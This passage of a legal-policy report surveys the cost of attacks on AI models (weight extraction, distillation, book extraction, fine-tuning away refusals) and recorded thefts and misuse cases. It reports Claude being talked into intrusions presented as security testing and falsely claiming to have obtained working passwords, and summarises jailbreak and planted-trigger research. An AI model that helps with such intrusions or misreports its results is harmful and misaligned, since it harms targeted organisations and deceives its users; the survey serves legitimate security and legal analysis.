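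OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards. A provider can remove the settings that the attack relies on or forbid customers to combine them. Forbidding the combination alone makes the attack about ten times as expensive. These changes don't prevent the attack completely, because the researchers also found versions that work when the API shows no probabilities, though the best of these needs about 15 times as many queries for each score.

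Nobody appears to have published a newer price for recovering a commercial model's weights. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for extraction attacks, still cites the 2024 work as its example of partial extraction from a production model. Later research has mostly looked at other leaks. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the few scores that real APIs still expose are enough to predict, better than chance, details in the model's internal state that the user's question didn't ask about. This is a privacy problem, but it doesn't let an attacker recover the weights.

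Most extraction research now aims to copy what a model can do. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these attacks as needing fewer and fewer queries, and warns that an attacker may finish before any defence reacts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) is more optimistic about detection because, although each query looks plausible on its own, the attacker has to send many, so evidence accumulates across the traffic. They could both be right, since a monitor that needs thousands of queries to detect an attack will miss an attacker who needs only 1,000.

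### How much ability distillation transfers

*D-Skill* (2026) reports the lowest price for copying an ability. An AI system compared how a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model had done the same tasks, then wrote the lessons into a document for the weaker model to read. On a test of spreadsheet work, this closed 83.4% of the gap between the two models. (If the stronger model had scored 90 and the weaker one 60, the weaker one would have risen to 85.) On simulated household tasks, it closed 94.6%. Distilling the lessons from 99 spreadsheet tasks cost $3.28, and the weaker model could then do such work at about an eighth of the stronger one's price.

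The tasks were narrow, and the weaker model's weights never changed. A rival couldn't build its own model this way, but for a few dollars it could write down how a better model does a particular job, which may be all a small competitor wants.

Ordinary distillation, which changes the student's weights, has given less complete results on harder subjects. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on answers that a frontier model gave with its safeguards in place. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The share grew with the frontier model's ability and with the amount of training data. The 40% figure can't be compared with the 83.4% from *D-Skill*, because the two gaps differ in size and subject.

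Some properties of a teacher model transfer to students more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that students gained abilities measured by benchmarks even when they trained on number sequences that the teacher had generated and that had no apparent connection to the benchmark. But when the teacher had a hidden, planted habit of refusing whenever a certain trigger appeared, students trained on its text inherited little of that habit. They inherited much more when they had access to the teacher's probabilities. This is a problem for a developer who plants a secret mark in its model in the hope of later finding it in a competitor's, because the competitor could copy the valuable abilities without the mark.

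### Distillation defences and the attacker they assume

Several teams have tried to make a model's answers useful to customers but poor as training material. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that such a defence means nothing until its designers say what attacker it should stop. This is almost the argument for a reasonable-attacker standard, reached from the engineering side. They describe an attacker by three things:

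- *Q*, the number of queries the attacker can send
- *D*, the number of different prompts the attacker has
- *P*, what the API lets a customer put in and see.

The first two are easy to confuse. Good prompts are expensive to write but extra queries are often cheap, so an attacker with 5,000 mathematics problems and 20,000 queries could ask each problem four times and keep the best answers. A developer that counts only queries would misjudge this attacker. *P* changes whenever the provider redesigns its API. For example, Anthropic used to let customers write the start of a model's reply, but removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

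Libon and colleagues tested one defence, antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher model's word choices to impair any student model trained on them. Its designers had found that it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% at the expense of a 20% drop in the teacher's, which is already a large loss for paying customers. Libon and colleagues assumed the weakest attacker in their scheme, who has 5,231 school-level mathematics problems and submits each one once. Tidying the collected answers before training raised the student's accuracy well above the designers' reported figure, without extra queries.

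Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $10 per million tokens, the 5,231 answers would cost about $52. The models were small (7 billion parameters for the teacher and 3 billion for the student), so the experiment doesn't show that a frontier model could be copied as cheaply. The results also show that testing a defence against a passive attacker can overstate its strength.

Other defences have the same weakness. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting a teacher's reasoning reduces how much students learn from it, even when the students are already fairly capable. Telling the teacher to reason obscurely instead left the students' accuracy within 3% of normal. *DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences using a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student. Libon and colleagues point out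 that both evaluations assume an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

Some providers have deployed defences of this kind. OpenAI, for example, shows customers a summary of its reasoning models' working instead of the full text. A developer that cited such summaries in a trade secret case as one of its reasonable measures should be able to say what kind of attacker it had tested them against. Tests against only a passive attacker would be weak evidence that the measure was reasonable.

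### Extracting books and other training data

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries with a simple, repetitive prompt and got ChatGPT, a commercial product, to reproduce more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are very unlikely to arise by chance.

Later researchers studied whole books rather than passages. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books and found that some models had memorised entire books almost word for word. Commercial models have more protection, because developers train them to refuse requests for memorised text and often filter their outputs.

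Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested that protection on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to go on, and kept asking. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the repeated requests | Jailbreak needed |
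|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes, after 258 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes, after 5,179 attempts |

GPT-4.1's cost was low because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The costs exclude the jailbreak attempts. Each row shows the best single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards. *Harry Potter* was also easy to extract. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers chose mostly books that an open model was known to have memorised. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

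Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted similar material from models without giving them any of the book's text. They paid for ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also fine-tuned the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. They trained the models to expand plot summaries into prose, as a company selling a writing assistant might well do. The fine-tuned models then reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books that were not used in the fine-tuning.

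The controls are the most convincing part. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no run longer than 26 words from the 81 test books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made books by more than 30 other authors extractable. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but machine-written stories had little effect. Fine-tuning must therefore have brought out text the models had memorised in their original training, rather than teaching them the books.

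The headline percentages are easy to misread because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more. In the tests across different authors, the models covered 48.5% of the average book, but about three-quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of the coverage, or roughly 3% of a book, came from runs of 50 words or more. The researchers compared the results with unrelated books and found that chance couldn't explain the coverage. The models reproduced far more of a few books than average, and GPT-4o produced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more. The researchers generated 100 answers for each excerpt but didn't report the total cost.

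A customer could trigger this kind of recall without meaning any harm. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) raises the case of a company that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own files and revives another party's confidential information. Trade secret law focuses on rivals and spies, so it offers little guidance on such a customer. The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models fits better because it takes into account personal data that someone obtains by accident.

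Findings about books may not hold for personal data, though. Models memorise repeated text more readily than text that appears once, and a famous novel appears in training data many times, while a private person's phone number might appear on a single page. But Liu and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on material full of personal details revived memorised data in a similar way, so the risk isn't limited to books.

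A regulator asking whether the likelihood of extraction is "insignificant" would want a measure that applies to individual records. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures the work needed to extract a passage as 2<sup>*b*</sup>, so each extra bit *b* doubles the attacker's work. A passage at 10 bits would take about a thousand attempts, and one at 40 bits about a trillion. These figures are theoretical, and the paper also estimates how far a real attacker would fall short of them. Extraction tended to take less work on larger models, so a developer that passed this test with one model would need to repeat it for a bigger successor.

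### Removing safeguards by fine-tuning

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for under $200. The same year, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken it.

Removing a model's refusals was still cheap in 2026, even for a much more capable model. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, then a leading open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. One tester cut its refusals of dangerous requests from 100% to 5% while keeping its main abilities. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that this took less than $500 in computing and about ten hours. Anthropic competes with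 Moonshot, so replication elsewhere would be useful, but the figure is in line with the earlier ones.

Such attacks are cheap because they mostly don't teach the model anything new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that a model has usually learned a great deal about harmful subjects before anyone trains it to refuse, so the attacker only has to remove the refusal. Teaching a model something it never knew should cost more. Some defences try to make refusals harder to remove, and others try to leave the model without harmful knowledge.

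### Making refusals harder to remove

Kuo and colleagues tested two different types of defence, TAR and SEAM. TAR includes simulated fine-tuning attacks in safety training so that the model's refusals survive them. SEAM sets up the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Both are designed to stop attackers who fine-tune. The researchers instead used two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The rate of harmful answers, which had been under 10% in most cases, rose to between 16% and 96%.

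The 96% is for a SEAM-protected model with 8 billion parameters, where a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. Even a single variant chosen beforehand succeeded 84% of the time. TAR did better, with harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model rising only from 5% to 26% on one benchmark. The researchers' own countermeasure brought success rates down by 10 to 20%, which helps but falls far short of solving the problem.

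*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. The researchers tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered. All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models were small, and a convincing answer from a weak model may not be much use to a criminal, so the rating measures lost safeguards better than it measures danger.

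Hossain and colleagues also observe that the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. A developer's expert evidence about a defence is therefore worth more to a court if someone other than the defence's inventor did the testing.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that "unlearning" methods, which try to erase hazardous knowledge after training, have tended to hide it rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading versions of these methods. In the same month, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine raised harmful compliance in Moonshot's newest open-weight model from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% without any training (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*,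 2026), so the cost of fine-tuning hardly limits misuse of a model like that.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some and filtered data for others. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. A less strict version sent some flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check, and this took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

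Filtering didn't measurably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what defences added after training had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues ask whether that is enough, and acknowledge that the computing required would be little obstacle to an attacker. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 300 million tokens on a model this size need about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A chip that performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the bill would be about $26, and an attacker could easily afford a hundred times that.

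The data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues already had 24,453 biology documents, which other scientists had compiled as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Those scientists put the cost of their datasets and tests at more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expertise to assemble good training material, though they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect.

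Filtering, however thorough, also cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies to it, for example through a search tool. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such text helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This may matter less than it seems, because a person who has already found the text can read it without the model's help.

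The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking may fall somewhere in between. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it didn't want to publish weights that would, in its words, "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The model kept its general coding skills, and Moonshot says it rivals top US models on coding (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). A good programmer might still work out much of hacking without having read about it.

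### A test with a million-dollar attacker

Most of these experiments assume an attacker with little money. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a much stronger one in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Their attacker has technical expertise, good training systems, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. On RAND's scale, that budget is too large for a single operation by a criminal syndicate but within range for one by a foreign intelligence agency.

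The OpenAI researchers took the role of this attacker, using the company's own training methods. Extra training easily reduced the model's refusals to near zero without hurting its other abilities. They then trained one version, with web browsing, to be as good as possible at biology, and trained another to be as good as possible at hacking.

The results were mostly below those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold in both subjects. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The biology version added little capability beyond that of other open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this training hadn't brought the model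 to High capability.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer, and it published few details that would let others repeat the work. It also gave the competing open models no such training, so the comparison understates what a determined attacker could do with them and probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The finding also reflects the methods and data of 2025, and attackers can now train on the outputs of better models.

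OpenAI had also removed about half of certain biology material from gpt-oss's training data, and found no clear effect when it compared the model with a similar one trained on the full amount. This doesn't contradict the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter caught, because a model trained on half of a large number of articles about viruses will still learn about viruses.

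This is the best available example of testing against a stated attacker, because it names a budget, describes the attacker's skills and measures what such a person could do. Few developers have followed it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Bengio and colleagues regard the real-world effectiveness of tamper-resistant safeguards as uncertain, partly because it is hard to test reliably.

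### Costs by attack and year

The table gives the main prices. The years are those in which the results appeared.

| Attack | Year | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 2024 | One layer of OpenAI's ada | $4 |
| | 2024 | One layer of OpenAI's babbage | $12 |
| | 2024 | One layer of GPT-3.5 | $2,000 to $8,000, estimated and never attempted |
| Distillation | 2026 | 83.4% of the gap between two OpenAI models on spreadsheet tasks, using written lessons | $3.28 |
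| Training-data extraction | 2023 | More than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT | About $200 |
| | 2026 | 76.8% of a *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.44 |
| | 2026 | 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $119.97, plus the jailbreak |
| Fine-tuning to remove refusals | 2023 | Llama 2 chat models | Under $200 |
| | 2026 | Kimi K2.5, refusals down from 100% to 5% | Under $500 and about ten hours |
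| Fine-tuning to add dangerous ability | 2025 | gpt-oss, still below OpenAI's High threshold | A seven-figure budget, assumed |

These results don't establish a trend. The only similar experiments from different years are the two on removing refusals. Both give only an upper limit on the price, so they don't show whether the cost rose or fell, and they used very different models. The two prices for extracting training data are hard to compare because one is for thousands of short passages and the other is for a single book. The prices for model extraction all come from one year, and providers have since changed the APIs involved. A litigant would have trouble using these experiments to prove that extraction has become steadily cheaper.

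The experiments are better evidence of how low some prices already are. The UK regulator's basic motivated intruder is closest to RAND's OC1 class, which has a budget of up to $1,000. That budget would now cover extracting a well-known book from some commercial models, distilling a narrow skill, or stripping the refusals from an open-weight model. Skill is more of a barrier, since the tester who spent ten hours on Kimi K2.5 was presumably a specialist. But the regulator's intruder can use the internet, and could avoid spending the $500 and the ten hours by finding an "uncensored" model that someone else has made. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published such versions of many open models.

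The same person couldn't recover a whole commercial model by querying it, because nobody has shown how to do that at any price. They probably couldn't afford to restore knowledge that had been carefully filtered out of a model either, if the data really costs tens of thousands of dollars. That would take at least the budget RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate, and the attempt to push gpt-oss towards High capability assumed an even larger budget.

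## Recorded thefts, distillation campaigns and intrusions

A cheap laboratory attack doesn't prove that anyone has used it outside the laboratory. Courts and regulators also consider past incidents. The EDPB, for example, treats earlier violations in comparable situations as a reason to expect more. Few public cases involve AI companies, and in the best-documented ones the accused already worked for the company.

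### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. He took more than 1,000 files this way. Google logged transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

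Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In one document, Zhisuan told colleagues that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

In December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. According to The Wire China, Google found those around 29 December, after a tip about his business activities in Beijing. By then, nineteen months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. While he was in China, a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google entrance on three days to make him appear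 to be at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The stolen secrets concerned Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

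The jury could convict only if Google had taken reasonable measures to protect the files. Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor login, confidentiality agreements, and limits on which employees could open the most sensitive files. These precautions were good enough for trade secret law, but they did not stop an engineer whose theft the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

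Weights would have been harder to take this way, because a terabyte of data is too large to paste into a notes application and a transfer of that size should stand out in the logs. But Google had also logged Ding's uploads, and its investigators found them only after the tip prompted them to look.

Ding's acquittal on espionage makes it less clear whether a developer should count him as a state attacker. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that he meant to give its officials secrets. The evidence suggested only that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A criminal court needs proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt, but a developer planning its security only has to judge what is likely. Ding had cited China's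 AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, so a state's offers of money for AI expertise may attract thieves even if it doesn't recruit them.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the department's first use of the Act, in February 2026, against two companies and a Russian broker of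 stolen trade secrets.

The sanctions partly fill a gap in trade secret law, because the State Department can sanction a foreign investor without taking it to an American court. But a fund that raises all its money in China may lose little, and sanctions can't recover a copied file. They also require a significant theft of trade secrets, so it is unclear whether they could apply to a company that only distilled a model.

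### xAI's departing staff

xAI made similar accusations against one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, in xAI's *Complaint* (2025). Li helped to train the company's Grok models and had access to every part of its technology. He had sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. On 25 July 2025, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly copied secrets from his company laptop to storage he controlled. xAI says that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. Three days later he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI.

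xAI's security team noticed irregularities during a routine check, according to NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft*. The company sued on 28 August, about a month after the alleged copying. If its account is accurate, it caught Li far sooner than Google caught Ding, but still after he had the files. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that a judge issued a temporary restraining order in September and that Li stood accused of stealing the "entire code base". xAI lists model weights among its trade secrets, but the public accusations have centred on source code.

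xAI also says that Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Li was one of eight engineers and executives who left xAI in the summer of 2025. The company's accusations against the others, which Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarises, are much more varied:

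- One allegedly copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed future plans.
- Two admitted keeping work chats on their own devices after they left.
- One tried and failed to open an internal document about data centres after starting at OpenAI.
- Two simply changed jobs, and xAI didn't accuse them of taking anything.

The judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for good in June 2026, though she thought xAI might have a claim against "a couple" of its former employees. Of the eight departures that xAI called a conspiracy, one or two may therefore have involved real theft. That would still be a high rate for a company whose secrets cost billions of dollars to develop.

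RAND puts insiders like Ding and Li in OC3, although neither man needed much money or any special tools. Both allegedly used access that their jobs required. A developer can't remove that access without stopping the work, but SL3's interfaces would make it harder for staff to copy weights.

### The LLaMA leak

The best-known loss of control over a large language model's weights is the leak of Meta's LLaMA, which involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta released this family of models, with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they had already spread.

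Meta's main protection was a promise from each recipient. The leak supports the EDPB's view that such promises are weak barriers. One dishonest or careless recipient was enough to cause a leak, and Meta was more likely to include one as it approved more applicants. If each of 1,000 recipients had independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63%.

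A licence, like Rockwell's agreements with its machine shops, may be enough for a lawsuit. But Rockwell could sue a competitor that had its drawings, whereas once strangers all over the world have a model, suing one of them doesn't make the weights secret again.

The LLaMA leak is most relevant to a developer that plans to give a powerful model to hundreds of universities, hospitals or testers and rely on their signed agreements. It is little help in understanding how thieves get closed weights, because Meta had chosen to share the model.

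### Distillation through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

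The three campaigns differed greatly in size. The exchange counts below come from AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement. The last column shows the estimated cost of the answers, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $10 per million tokens.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main target | Illustrative cost |
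|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning | $1,500 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use, coding | $34,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools | $130,000 |

The real costs were probably higher, because agents' answers can be long and the estimate leaves out prompts, resellers' fees and training a student model. Even at five times these prices, each campaign would cost less than the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to an OC3 attacker. An established AI company could easily afford that, and so could many smaller competitors.

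Accounts were harder for the developers to get than money. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, they bought access through resellers that ran large clusters of accounts and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each across the three campaigns. A busy programmer could legitimately send that many, so a per-account limit would have caught little distillation unless it also drove away paying customers. Anthropic instead linked accounts through their IP addresses, payment patterns and information that pointed to particular researchers.

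MiniMax reportedly redirected its distillation campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A developer therefore can't assume it will have weeks to study attacks on a new model before a determined competitor starts collecting the model's answers.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic can count the exchanges from its own logs, so the totals are probably its strongest evidence. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about who was behind the accounts, since resellers stood between Anthropic and the users. Anthropic also can't prove from its logs what happened to the answers. A company might have used some of them only for validation, as Musk said AI companies commonly do.

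The false accounts would help Anthropic in a trade secret claim because they are evidence of misrepresentation. How the law classifies the conduct matters less to a developer deciding what to defend against. Well-funded competitors have a strong reason to collect a leading model's answers, and at least one developer says it has caught three of them doing so.

### Intrusions carried out with AI

AI could weaken the distinctions between RAND's attacker classes by doing some of the work of skilled staff. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators got Claude to comply by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It reported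 that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators still had to check its results and the campaign wasn't fully automatic. Anthropic had reasons to publicise its model's abilities and to show that it could catch misuse. But admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing, which makes the basic account more believable.

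Taken literally, the 80–90% estimate means that ten people could do work that once needed 50 to 100. A ten-person criminal group (OC3) would then have enough labour for some operations that RAND assigns to a 100-person state team (OC4), but it would still lack a state's legal powers, spies and stock of secret software flaws. The group in Anthropic's case was probably capable already, so the case is better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers labour than that it turns beginners into experts.

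Anthropic found the campaign because the attackers used its service, where it could monitor their requests and close their accounts. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid that monitoring. The model's safeguards would not stop them for long, as the tests on Moonshot's models showed. Developers may therefore detect fewer of these attacks while more people become able to carry them out.

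### Thefts that nobody reports

Public cases overrepresent attackers who could be identified and taken to court. Ding and Li lived in California and worked for the companies that accused them. If an intelligence agency copied a weight file undetected, no prosecutor could bring a case. A developer that discovered such a theft might also keep it secret to protect its share price, and SB 53 would usually allow it to do so.

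No theft of a leading developer's closed weights appears to be publicly known, but this is weak evidence of good security. If each theft independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) that the public had heard of none after five thefts. The 10% is invented, but the true figure could easily be lower for thefts by the most capable states.

A victim may also be unable to prove what a thief did with its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that without deep access to a finished model, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a particular ability. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed partly because xAI couldn't point to any use of its secrets there. So neither a lawsuit nor its dismissal establishes whether anything was stolen.

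### Which attackers are now foreseeable

The media company in the EDPB's example had to consider earlier attacks on other media companies as well as on its own servers. By analogy, an AI developer should consider what happened at Google and Anthropic, although the EDPB was writing about personal data rather than model weights.

| Attacker | Closest public case | Is the attacker foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
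| Employee with ordinary access | Ding, and the allegations against Li | Yes, for any leading developer |
| Competitor using false accounts | The campaigns that Anthropic reported | Yes, for any developer selling access to a leading model |
| Approved recipient of the weights | The LLaMA leak | Yes, if the developer shares weights widely |
| State-linked hackers | The campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Probably, for the most capable models |
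| Criminals breaking in from outside | Breaches in other industries, such as the DSG card theft | Probably, though with less direct evidence |
| Soldiers seizing a data centre | None | Not on the strength of earlier cases |

Theft by employees is the clearest example of a foreseeable threat. Ding took chip designs rather than weights, but both are valuable files that some staff must be able to use. After prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, a leading developer could hardly tell a court that it had no reason to expect theft by its own engineers.

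State-linked hackers are harder to classify, because no public case shows them taking a leading developer's weights. But earlier breaches are only one of the EDPB's factors. A state could gain a great deal from a leading model, and its hackers face little risk of imprisonment in the United States or Europe. Both facts count towards treating them as likely attackers even without a known theft.

A developer doesn't always have to be able to stop an attacker it can foresee. It could argue that protection against the most capable states is too expensive, as a roof was for DuPont, or doesn't yet exist. That argument is much weaker for theft by employees, since monitoring, restricted copying and prompt review of logs already exist. Yet Google DeepMind recommends only about SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, for some dangerous models. After the Ding case, Google would find it difficult to defend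 that omission.

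## Open release under each legal standard

A developer with closed weights can quickly tighten its controls after a case like Ding's, but once it has published the weights, it can do very little beyond monitoring their use. Publication makes the data protection test harder to pass, ends trade secret protection for the weights, and usually takes them outside US export control.

### What publication changes

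The ICO distinguishes between releasing anonymised information within an organisation, to a defined group and to the public. It wants a "very robust approach" to public release, because the organisation loses control of the data, can hardly ever retract it and doesn't know what recipients intend. When releasing to a defined group, the organisation can consider what those particular people know and can do, and can use contracts and access controls to reduce the risk. It may therefore be able to include more detail, though it must still consider that outsiders might break in or members might share the data.

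The EDPB similarly distinguishes internal AI models, which only employees can attack, from public ones, which an unknown number of people can attack with "an unknown range of methods". Regulators may therefore expect more testing and more resistance to attack before they accept that a public model is anonymous, but neither the ICO nor the EDPB specifies how much more.

Publishing a model also gives more people legal duties. According to the EDPB, an organisation that deploys someone else's model containing personal data should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If a published model turned out to contain recoverable personal data, thousands of businesses might each be responsible for their own copy, and the developer would have no list of whom to warn.

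Under trade secret law, an owner that posts its secret on the internet loses protection for it, however well it guarded the file before. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history undisclosed, so a developer could still protect those as trade secrets. Trade secret law doesn't help decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish, because owners are free to disclose their own secrets.

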